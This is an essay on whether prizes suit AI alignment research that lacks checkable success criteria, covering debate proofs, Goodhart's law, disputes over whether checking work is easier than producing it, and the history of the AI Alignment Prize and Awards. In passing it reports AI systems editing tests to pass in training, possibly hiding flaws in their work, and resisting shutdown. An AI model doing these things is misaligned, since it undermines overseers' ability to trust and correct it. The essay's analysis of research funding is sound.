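# Prizes for AI alignment problems that have no checkable success criterion

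## What a prize needs, and what many alignment problems lack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes AI alignment as research into ways of building and using AI so that it does what people intend, causes no harmful side effects and stays under human control. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings that researchers give the word. In the first, an aligned system reliably does the tasks people give it. In the second, it does not create or worsen undesirable social trends once people put it to use. In the third, which is the oldest, it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests, up to and including taking control. The alignment contests held since 2017 grew mostly out of worry about systems that would pursue such goals.

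A funder who wants more of this research can pay for it in advance or afterwards. A grant pays in advance for a project, a fellowship pays for a person's time over a fixed term, and hiring pays for a person's continuing work. A prize pays for a result after it exists, whoever produced it. Writers on research funding often call advance payments "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding.

Most alignment funding is push funding. UK AISI's Alignment Project chose its first 60 grant holders from more than 800 applications on the strength of their proposals. According to crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI's safety fellowship pays $3,850 a week from September 2026 to February 2027, or about $80,000 in total. Resolution, a research organisation set up in 2026 by members of UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, aims to employ 40 to 80 people within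 two years. Its philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, is providing a base of $108 million, and $52 million more that depends on hiring success and computing needs, not on research results (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

Grants and prizes differ mainly in who carries the risk. If a project fails, a grant funder has lost the money, whereas a researcher competing for a prize has worked without pay.

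### When prizes work

Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (31 July 2026) lists the usual conditions for a prize to suit a problem. Nobody should be able to predict who will solve it, since otherwise the funder could pay the obvious candidate. The funder must know what the target is, though not how to reach it. A solution must be easy to verify, which saves the judges' time and prevents disputes over who won. Delaney adds that publicity helps, because reputation can motivate more effort than the money alone would justify.

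The unpredictability condition concerns information. Grant applicants know things about their own ability and ideas that they cannot easily prove to a grantmaker. A prize funder does not have to judge ability in advance, because those who have it show it by delivering a solution.

Spaceflight is the standard example of a target that can be stated. In an early post, *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, a LessWrong member who wanted to donate to alignment work but could not tell which group deserved the money gave the example of building the cheapest spaceship that can take three people to 100 kilometres and fly again within two weeks. People can see whether a team has done this without having an opinion about rocketry. AI Impacts, a research group that compiled a dataset of past prizes, lists six from the XPrize foundation, one of which had paid out, to the aerospace company Scaled Composites.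 The LessWrong member asked why there was no XPrize for AI safety, and answered that nobody seemed close to being able to write down a similar target.

The spaceship contest had a checkable criterion, meaning a test of success, stated beforehand, that competent people or a program would apply with the same result. Delaney's requirement that verification be easy is slightly different, and a problem can meet one condition without the other. If a researcher reports that an AI model trained for a month behaves in a certain way, everyone may agree that repeating the training would settle the matter, but the check would take as much work as the original. An essay on the nature of goals takes an hour to read, but two experts may reach opposite opinions of it. A prize needs a test that is easy to carry out and whose result judges will agree on.

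The cost of checking entries matters more as a contest grows. If *n* people enter and each entry costs *v* to check, the funder pays the purse plus *n* × *v*. When a program does the checking, *v* is close to zero, and a thousand entries cost hardly more to check than ten. When a senior researcher needs a day for each, a thousand entries take about four working years, and the field is short of senior researchers. Delaney contrasts mathematical proofs, which are far easier to verify than to find, with policy work, where judging whether an idea is good can be harder than coming up with it.

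Alignment meets the first condition about as well as any field does. The LessWrong member's complaint was that there was no way to tell which organisation would make the most progress. People disagree about the other two conditions. Delaney thinks prizes are promising for hardware that verifies how a data centre is being used, because engineers can specify in detail what they need. But Delaney is "pessimistic that we can specify in enough detail" what a solution to alignment should look like, even for some narrow part of the problem.

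### Why the target is hard to state

One reason for the pessimism is that alignment is hard to test safely, which has little to do with the skill of the people writing the rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment with research on making AI more capable. Capability researchers train a model, run it on a benchmark that measures roughly what they want, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do something harmful when it had the chance, and they cannot safely give it the chance and watch.

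So researchers study proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people actually want. In a contest, the organisers reward the proxy. Bowkis and colleagues list tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal workings. Experts have to judge how much a good result on any of these tells us about the real question, and they may reasonably disagree.

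Bowkis and colleagues use a spectrum from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It runs from "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether the work succeeded, to "fuzzy" tasks, where it is harder to say what a good output is. Four points along this spectrum are useful for designing a prize.

**A machine-checked proof.** In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, two AI systems argue about a claim until the dispute narrows to something a human judge can settle directly. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a debate protocol in 2023 with a proof that it works. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem". *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to take Irving's word that it is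 correct. A funder could offer a prize for a theorem like this by publishing the formal statement and paying for a file that passes the checker.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result with a protocol that is easy to describe. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob then either shows that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one sub-claim on which to continue. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she says support the claim, he finds a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If she had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single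 false report could have decided the claim, and Bob might have had to read all 50 to find it. He may object to that breakdown as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues call the general measure of fragility ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. In a debate *d* rounds deep, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so about ρ^*d* repetitions, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to catch Alice almost certainly. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

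All this is checkable, but the mathematics represents the human judge as a function that returns one fixed answer to each question. No proof checker can settle whether real judges behave that way or whether their answers are any good. A prize could reward a proof of the theorem, but somebody would still have to decide what the theorem was worth.

**A score on hidden tests.** In a scored contest, a program runs each entry on cases the entrant has not seen and computes a number, which determines the ranking. The Alignment Research Center (ARC, a non-profit with no connection to the ARC Prize for the ARC-AGI puzzles) is running one with the contest platform AIcrowd, for algorithms that estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights. Delaney suggests another, in which entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor, which must flag a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability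 on a fixed computing budget. The ranking in a scored contest is hard to dispute, but people can question whether the winning supervisor would notice malicious actions that differ from those in the test.

**A verdict on which experts mostly agree.** For some questions nobody can write down a rule for success, yet experts who look at an entry tend to reach the same view of it. A contest that relies on expert opinion is a judged contest. ARC's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, relied on something like this. Its judges looked for a case in which each proposal would fail, and readers can usually agree about a clear counterexample once they see it. However, Bowkis and colleagues identify a class of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a panel may be unanimous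 and still wrong.

**For some questions, experts disagree about what would count as an answer.** Suppose a new training method makes a language model state fewer falsehoods, and the question is whether it improves alignment. Someone who thinks of alignment as reliability will say it does, and so may someone who worries about misinformation. Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher worried about AI takeover may object to the method because it works, since it makes systems more competent without improving their goals. More careful judging would not settle this, because the three agree about what the method does but want different things from it. Delaney's idea of a very large prize for "solving alignment", payable when a diverse panel is confident that someone has, would put off this disagreement until the panel had to decide.

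### The word "preparadigmatic"

People in the field call this last condition "preparadigmatic", meaning that a field's members do not yet share problems, methods and standards for a good answer. The term comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a mature science rests on paradigms. In the narrower of his two senses, these are solved problems that everyone in the field accepts as models of good work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of solving them, and supplies the standard for measuring a proposed solution. Before a science has one, in what Kuhn sometimes called its pre-paradigm period, rival schools work with different methods and theories and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals.

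The lack of a standard for success is a problem for anyone offering a prize. In Kuhn's account, a field's pre-paradigm period ends when one school solves the problems it shares with its rivals so impressively that their followers join it. If Kuhn is right, the achievement a funder would most like to reward sets its own standard of success, which nobody could have written into the prize rules beforehand.

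The research group Dovetail, in a note titled *Pre-paradigmatic*, uses that term for alignment in general and in particular for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes something an agent with goals. Agent foundations has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods, though Dovetail thinks researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining. Much of Dovetail's own work is therefore looking for definitions.

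Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disputes that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks perform their computations, is preparadigmatic. Sharkey argues that the subject took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. For example, showing that one artificial neuron responds to a particular famous person counts as a contribution for the same reason that it does when the neuron is in a brain. Sharkey allows that someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it preparadigmatic.

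The same post also suggests that having a paradigm is not enough to make a problem suitable for a prize. Interpretability researchers had for some years treated the "feature" as the basic unit of a network, but Sharkey reports that they still had no satisfactory definition of one and that the approach built on it was in crisis. A prize for finding features would have had a paradigm behind it but no agreed definition of what it was paying for. Delaney raises a related worry that an interpretability prize tied to a particular approach might be much less relevant within a year.

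### Rewarding the measure

Offering the prize for a proxy that people can check would avoid these difficulties but run into Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for the measure. This can happen even if the proxy tracked the goal quite well before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. Li and colleagues mention an example from training AI systems to write software. Passing the tests is normally good evidence that a program works, but in slightly misconfigured training environments, systems rewarded for passing have often learned to edit the tests.

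Human entrants behave similarly, and Delaney warns that a large prize with badly drawn conditions invites them to game the rules. A panel of judges does not solve the problem, because competitors can study the judges and aim at looking good to them. A smaller prize might reduce the incentive to game the rules, but it would also attract less of the intended effort.

Supporters of contests think the effort they attract justifies a good deal of imprecision. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment* estimates that competitors together spend two to ten times the purse, and adds that a prize draws people no grantmaker would have thought to fund, because it specifies the goal but not the method. A LessWrong contributor hopes, in *Pulling on AI safety with money*, that large purses would bring in the kind of founders and financiers who have moved so quickly into building AI. Even a modest contest can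 find talented people. Under the forum copy of *AI safety prizes*, a commenter named Austin recalls an essay competition and believes the organisers' partner then hired its winner as an editor.

Opponents argue that contests reward whatever can be judged, which in alignment is often not what matters. They think the extra effort makes matters worse because it draws capable people away from important questions that are hard to judge. The LessWrong contributor who hopes prizes will attract founders and financiers concedes that they would be "laser focused on whatever we specify" and might leave once they had the cash, but does not consider this a fatal flaw if funders choose their targets carefully. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether anyone can tell a good target from a bad one before the money is spent.

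## Whether good alignment work can be recognised

The funder of a prize doesn't have to predict who will do good work, but someone still has to recognise it. Some people doubt that anyone can do this in alignment, and expect a large prize to attract mostly worthless entries. Others think checking research is much easier than doing it, and expect that a few competent judges could pick out the good work from many entries.

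### Why money might not find it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first people to write about alignment, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the field has no "recognition function" for distinguishing real progress. *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as versatile as a person, will kill everyone. He thinks most researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars of new funding would mostly pay for noise that drowned out the little progress others were making.

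He also considers a funder who pays $5 million each to acknowledged geniuses from other subjects. Such people have usually proved themselves in fields where everyone soon finds out which results are good, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would do equally well without that feedback. He adds that they chose subjects in which their talent would show, which may not be the subjects that most needed it, and that the aptitude for alignment is probably rare in any group. In his view, neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad unless he evaluated everything himself. He makes a partial exception for very able people, especially in their twenties, who are genuinely interested and have done the reading.

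Part of this is an argument for prizes. If success elsewhere is a poor guide to success in alignment, a funder does better to wait for results than to bet on people. Yudkowsky therefore has more hope, though "not significant hope", in a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produces good work. The rest of his argument weakens the case for such a promise. If hardly anyone can recognise good work, paying afterwards replaces the difficulty of choosing people with the difficulty of judging their work.

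We can at least look for evidence of how rare the ability is. If Yudkowsky were nearly alone in seeing where the difficulties lie, other people's accounts should miss most of them. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that ARC's report on ELK describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's. This is good evidence that more than one person can find the problems, but weaker evidence that those people would agree about which proposals solve them.

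In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), John Wentworth makes a more general version of the argument that does not depend on anything about AI. He writes that "When non-experts cannot distinguish true expertise from noise, money cannot buy expertise." He compares money to one ingredient in a chemical reaction. Making ammonia takes nitrogen and hydrogen, so someone with a few grams of hydrogen gets no more ammonia by adding tons of nitrogen. Rich people and governments often have plenty of money but lack knowledge. Wentworth's example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer protected his wife and children by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have afforded any treatment, but thousands of healers claimed to have one, and he couldn't tell which claim was true.

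The king's lack of medical knowledge was only part of the problem, because nobody had yet tested cowpox against the other remedies, for example by counting how many people fell ill in the next epidemic with and without it. A large reward for any treatment that passed such a test might have brought the farmer forward without the king having to learn medicine. A buyer needs expertise mainly where no such test exists.

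Yudkowsky's example of a technology beyond its audience is an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People could study the design without seeing why the air would come out cold, but they could switch the machine on and feel that it did. Alignment researchers cannot safely test a powerful AI system this way, so for the questions they care about most, they are closer to having to judge a proposal without testing it.

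### The reply that checking is easier

Yudkowsky argued that people could not verify an AI's plan for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would end the danger from other AI systems. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He bases this on practical experience and gives no detailed argument.

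He also concedes that people often settle disputes about method slowly, by seeing what works. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not settle these disputes until it is too late, and some of the highest-level questions will depend on careful reasoning instead. He also acknowledges that researchers in other fields tend to pick problems they can just about solve, whereas nobody chose alignment for being solvable.

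Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, made a fuller case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that work is generally easier to evaluate than to produce. For a large class of formal problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that it cannot always find one quickly. Leike also gave everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

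Leike's evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Chance accounts for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, but the figure does not support much confidence in any single decision.

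Leike also lists exceptions, where evaluating something is harder than producing it. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data contains one. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot measure what is in them without a laboratory, and poor products flood the market. Supplements seem the closest of these to alignment, since buyers can see the product but have no reliable way to tell whether it works.

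Leike grants that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment, and that checking may become much harder when someone has deliberately hidden a flaw or when it is unsafe to run the code. He is least confident about conceptual work, where he thinks the best available measure of progress is whether other researchers see any, and they largely disagree. His optimism is therefore mostly about research that produces measurements, and it could support a prize for a measurable result better than a prize for a new idea about what alignment requires.

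Both men also point out that if checking were no easier than producing, anyone who solved alignment would be unable to convince the rest of the world that the solution was any good. That would be bad news, but that is not evidence that checking is easier. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), another of Leike's posts, one participant predicted the opposite problem, that a bad proposal might find plenty of supporters. The participant's reason was that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show.

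### How much easier it would have to be

Wentworth and Christiano debated this point in the same comments. Wentworth objected, citing Goodhart's law, that choosing the proposals that look best to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and that 2^100 of them would actually work. A document picked at random from the promising ones then works with probability 2^−100, which is effectively zero. Picking the most impressive-looking one does not help, because all of them already look good to the reviewer.

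Christiano replied that this kind of counting gives the same answer however good the reviewer is, until the reviewer is almost perfect. He thought this must be wrong, because the reviewer's skill ought to matter a great deal. He added that the argument would count against human researchers as much as AI systems. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can see how they arrived at them, which gives them a reason for trust beyond how the finished document looks. He agreed that the crux was whether the reviewer's skill changes the odds.

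Most contest entrants are trying to solve the problem, not submitting random documents, so the share of working proposals should be far higher than the counting argument suggests. But a prize judge usually sees only the finished document, which is the situation Wentworth considers worst. The prize money also gives some entrants a reason to focus on persuading the judge rather than solving the problem.

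When good entries are rare, even a judge who is much better than chance may approve mostly bad ones. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest and 10 of the entries are good. A judge who approves 90% of the good entries and 10% of the bad ones will approve 9 good entries and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the approved entries deserve the money. To raise that share to about half, the judge would have to approve no more than 1% of the bad entries. Leike made a similar point in the comments about AI-generated research, where rejecting bad proposals matters more than catching every good one because computers can always generate more. Overlooking good entries does more harm in a contest among people, because someone whose good entry was overlooked may not enter the next one.

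The effort needed to learn how to judge work is harder to see. Christiano said there was "basically no question" that recognising a good encryption system was easier than designing one. The commenter who had mentioned cryptography asked how long people had spent learning to recognise good systems, which meant discovering the kinds of attack that a system has to resist. He guessed that once people knew this, designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

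Wentworth argued that checking work is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because researchers in those fields have found precise formulations of the things they study. He thought alignment researchers had not found such formulations. Christiano replied that a good formulation is itself easier to recognise than to invent.

Both points can be true. A physicist may recognise a good definition of energy in an afternoon, but only after years of training in a subject that took many people centuries to build. A prize budget that covers the judges' hours does not cover the research that would teach them what to look for. How much of that research remains to be done in alignment is an empirical question. If experts regularly approved proposals after weeks of study and basic flaws then turned up, that would count against Christiano's view. If experts from rival schools, working separately,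 found the same flaws in a proposal, that would count against Wentworth's.

### A buyer who does not know what to ask for

Wentworth returned to the subject in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Wentworth thinks anyone who delegates alignment research to an AI will be in the client's position, and that a more capable expert will not help much because the main obstacle is the client's ignorance.

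Wentworth describes several ways that hiring an expert can go wrong. The expert may supply something that looks right and hide its problems, or the client and expert may each wrongly think they understand the other. The client may also hire someone equally ignorant, since it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fool. Wentworth thinks that in most such cases the client doesn't notice that anything is wrong, which rules out the usual remedy of trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

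His example is deliberately crude. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for looking inside the model correctly reports that it is not planning to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody has noticed that the answer, though not deceptive, has no particular connection with whether people will be happy.

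A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought he had overlooked the main source of hope, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. A careful organisation could go step by step and think at length about each of the AI's proposals, although it would also need safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build. The reviewer agreed that a reckless organisation might end up like the client in the video.

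Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial understanding to help. This means that prize judges do not have to be able to solve the problem, but they do have to know enough to notice the most likely ways a solution could fail. A funder could pay to teach them this.

A funder's ignorance can do harm both when the problem is chosen and when the entries are judged. If a prize asks for something impossible, such as a drawing of seven mutually perpendicular red lines, good judging cannot rescue the contest. Honest judges would have to reject every entry, and otherwise the money would go to whoever produced the most convincing drawing. Wentworth's claim that clients do not notice such failures is the empirical part of his argument, and it would be weaker if funders who knew little about a subject often found out, without expert help, that they had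 bought bad work.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

How easily people can check research depends partly on what they can check it against. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

Some alignment research is what Leike, now at Anthropic, calls "number go up" research, in which people ask whether a score has improved. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that progress on this problem can be measured by the "performance gap recovered". For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct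 answers, a strong model that scores 75% when trained by the supervisor has recovered half of the gap.

A score like this makes it easy to compare thousands of attempts, but the researchers can compute it only for questions whose correct answers they have, and they want to use the method on questions whose answers they lack. Checking fails in this kind of research when the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic still called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even as it used benchmarks for deception, flattery and other common failures to guide its automated researchers.

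People judge most empirical science by asking whether the experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what the interpretation predicts, rather than by a single number. Carlsmith calls this "normal science" and thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating it, thanks to repeated contact with evidence and to formal methods such as mathematics. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer.

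Evaluation gets worse when evidence is scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, for example, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. Alignment researchers have plenty of evidence about present systems but only indirect evidence about the more powerful ones that worry people most. Two judges may agree that an experiment was excellent and still disagree about whether its result will hold for those systems.

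For conceptual research there is little to check against except more thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's examples from outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment he includes the original proposals for debate, the ELK research agenda and attempts to define agency formally.

He defines the category by how people can check the work when they need to, not by how much original thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it. For a long time, no one could test writers' hypotheses about AI systems that pretend to be aligned, but improvements in AI have since made some of them testable.

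Recognition can fail because a writer plays to the reader's biases, perhaps unintentionally, or because the reader doesn't know what to think. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are original or forceful while disagreeing about the conclusions, so a panel could perhaps reward quality without settling the truth. He still thinks the level of disagreement is a reason for pessimism. Something similar may be true of alignment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimates that experienced researchers agreed on which of two safety proposals was better 77% of the time, after discussing their differences and setting aside judgements they were unsure of.

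Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate the empirical research and then use it to improve how people evaluate everything else. But Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise AI on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable labels did not benefit from more reasoning. He thinks researchers can work around the problem by concentrating on areas with measurable results and writing detailed marking schemes for some of the others.

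Bowkis and colleagues worry that this would not be enough. An overall safety assessment depends on fuzzy judgements as well as scores, and they argue that AI researchers could produce compelling but disastrously wrong assessments without intending to deceive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that people who make AI more capable can eventually check their progress against something objective, such as revenue, while alignment researchers have only human judgement.

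### When AI produces the entries

When people say that checking work is easier than producing it, they usually mean for the same person. That can be true of every researcher, and checking can still become the slow part if machines produce most of the work. The agents that Wen and colleagues built worked on a problem with a score, so their attempts were easy to compare. A prize for conceptual work that accepted AI-assisted entries might attract far more arguments than its judges had time to read.

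Entries produced by AI models may also be harder to judge one by one. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook, for example, can try to follow the physics or can consider the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it, and most people do some of both. People judging a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well. Carlsmith thinks such evidence might be harder to get for an AI model.

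How much an output reveals also depends on who made it. In another of his examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented one so good, but a superintelligent suspect could have. Contest judges rely on a similar assumption when they take a detailed, coherent argument as a sign of careful thought, and that assumption becomes less safe when entrants can have an AI supply the detail.

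A funder offering a prize has less need to know whether competitors are trying, because it pays nothing for work they withhold. However, if no good entries arrive, the funder cannot tell whether the problem was too hard or the competitors were not trying. If an entry is persuasive but wrong, the judges have little evidence about how its author arrived at it.

Carlsmith suggests ways to test whether people can judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reach those results. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those readers. If it usually helped, Wentworth would have less reason to think the client's ignorance is the main obstacle. If the readers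 still approved the flawed arguments, Christiano and Leike would have less reason to be confident about conceptual work. Success with planted mistakes would be weaker evidence than failure, because the researchers who plant a mistake already know what kind to look for.

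## How expert panels judge conceptual entries

Christiano and Wentworth, who disagreed about how easily people can recognise good alignment work, have both judged contests that attracted mostly conceptual entries. Christiano had the final say in the AI Alignment Prize of 2017 and 2018, and Wentworth sat on the panel of the AI Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023. The organisers of such a contest publish a call for entries and tell the judges what to look for. The judges read and rank the entries, and the organisers pay the winners and sometimes explain the result publicly.

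### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 of Christiano's money for novel ideas about AI alignment. An entry could be any length and could be technical, philosophical or strategic, provided that its author first published it online during the contest. General AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems did not qualify. The only guidance on judging was that the judges would decide "subjectively" and Christiano would make the final decision.

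Potential entrants had to guess at some of the criteria. A professional alignment researcher asked whether to leave the contest to newcomers, and the organisers urged experts to enter. Another commenter suggested linking to existing articles that would have made the shortlist, to show what the organisers wanted. A third pointed out that people who waited could build on earlier entries, and proposed giving the earlier authors some of the credit. After the results came out, one reader said they had not realised that a blog post could count.

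In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported more than 40 entries, tripled the prize money to $15,000 and named six winners. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won $5,000 for a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate, and five others won $2,000 each. The judges wrote that they "aren't fans" of one winner's overall proposal but found its philosophical ideas intriguing. Judges with no fixed criterion can thus reward the good part of a flawed entry that a program checking only whether the proposal worked would have rejected.

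The organisers also emailed feedback, which early entrants could use to improve their work before the deadline. *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, by one of the organisers, summarises the usual advice. Many entrants had built proposals out of notions such as empathy or respect, whose inner workings nobody understands. The organiser compared this to building a bridge with materials that are still on the far bank. Training a neural network to imitate human values would not help either, because the imitation might pass many tests without being right for the right reasons.

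When a commenter defended designing from the top down, the organiser replied that many pages of the commenter's own software design had not advanced the organiser's understanding of alignment, and added "That's the criterion I use." This criterion depends on what the judge already believes. Other commenters thought a system could be trustworthy without being fully understood, if there were formal guarantees about its behaviour. A judge who agreed with them might have learned something from entries that did not advance this organiser's understanding.

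### Why the prize ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran three more rounds in 2018. The table adds up what they paid.

| Round | Open | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Mar 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 |

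LessWrong, the forum that hosted the prize, lists a total of $50,000 on its page about the prize, but the amounts given there for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suggested that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of the year. It drew only ten entries, fewer than two a month, compared with about 20 a month when the prize began. In *Announcement*, their notice of the final results, they wrote that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form.

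Readers offered several explanations. One thought that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. The commenter had felt the same way by the second round. Others said that the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy or Alexander Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards, which gives this view some support.

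An organiser blamed the novelty wearing off and the small amounts of money and prestige on offer. Less prestige would mean fewer entries, which would reduce the prestige further. Some prestige came from outside. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley published a short notice when Turner, a former intern, won a first prize in the fourth round (CHAI, 2019).

These explanations are hard to tell apart with only four rounds of data. If novelty had been the main attraction, the number of entries should have fallen most after the first round, but it fell only from 40 to 37. The large fall came after the second round, in which a 67-page academic paper won first prize and two earlier winners won again. That fits the discouragement explanation better. However, the third round began only two weeks after the second closed, and the organisers reported the number of participants for it rather than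 entries, whereas people had previously sent in several entries each.

One reader expected the decline in entries to correct itself, because each remaining entrant had a better chance of winning. The average payment per entry did rise more than fivefold, but entrants could not have known this in advance, and entries kept falling. One commenter thought a winning entry would take about a month, which is a lot of work for an average of a few hundred dollars in the early rounds. An organiser doubted that a tenfold increase in prize money would help, expecting it mostly to attract bad entries.

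The organisers' time was another limit. One called it the main cost and said it was not fun to work on a project that was not growing. Another promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month. Readers sent several reminders, and one who later looked for the write-up could not find it.

The prize prompted some good work. Garrabrant said his winning essay had sat in his drafts folder for months, a fifth written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. Kosoy said that without the prize she would have written the research agenda that won the third round much later or not at all. Some people wanted the organisers to pay only for work that the prize had prompted, and one objected when the 67-page paper won, because work on it had clearly begun before the contest. The funder replied that every winner would then have to make it look as though the prize had made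 a difference, which would be hard to check.

An organiser eventually concluded from the comments that the money would do more good bringing new people into the field. The organiser thought beginners need gradual rewards, which a contest with a few large prizes does not provide.

### The AI Alignment Awards

Two later contests tried to solve some of these problems by asking narrower questions and aiming mainly at people who had never done alignment research. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* presented both questions as key subproblems. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable system that does not resist being turned off. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, since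 renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

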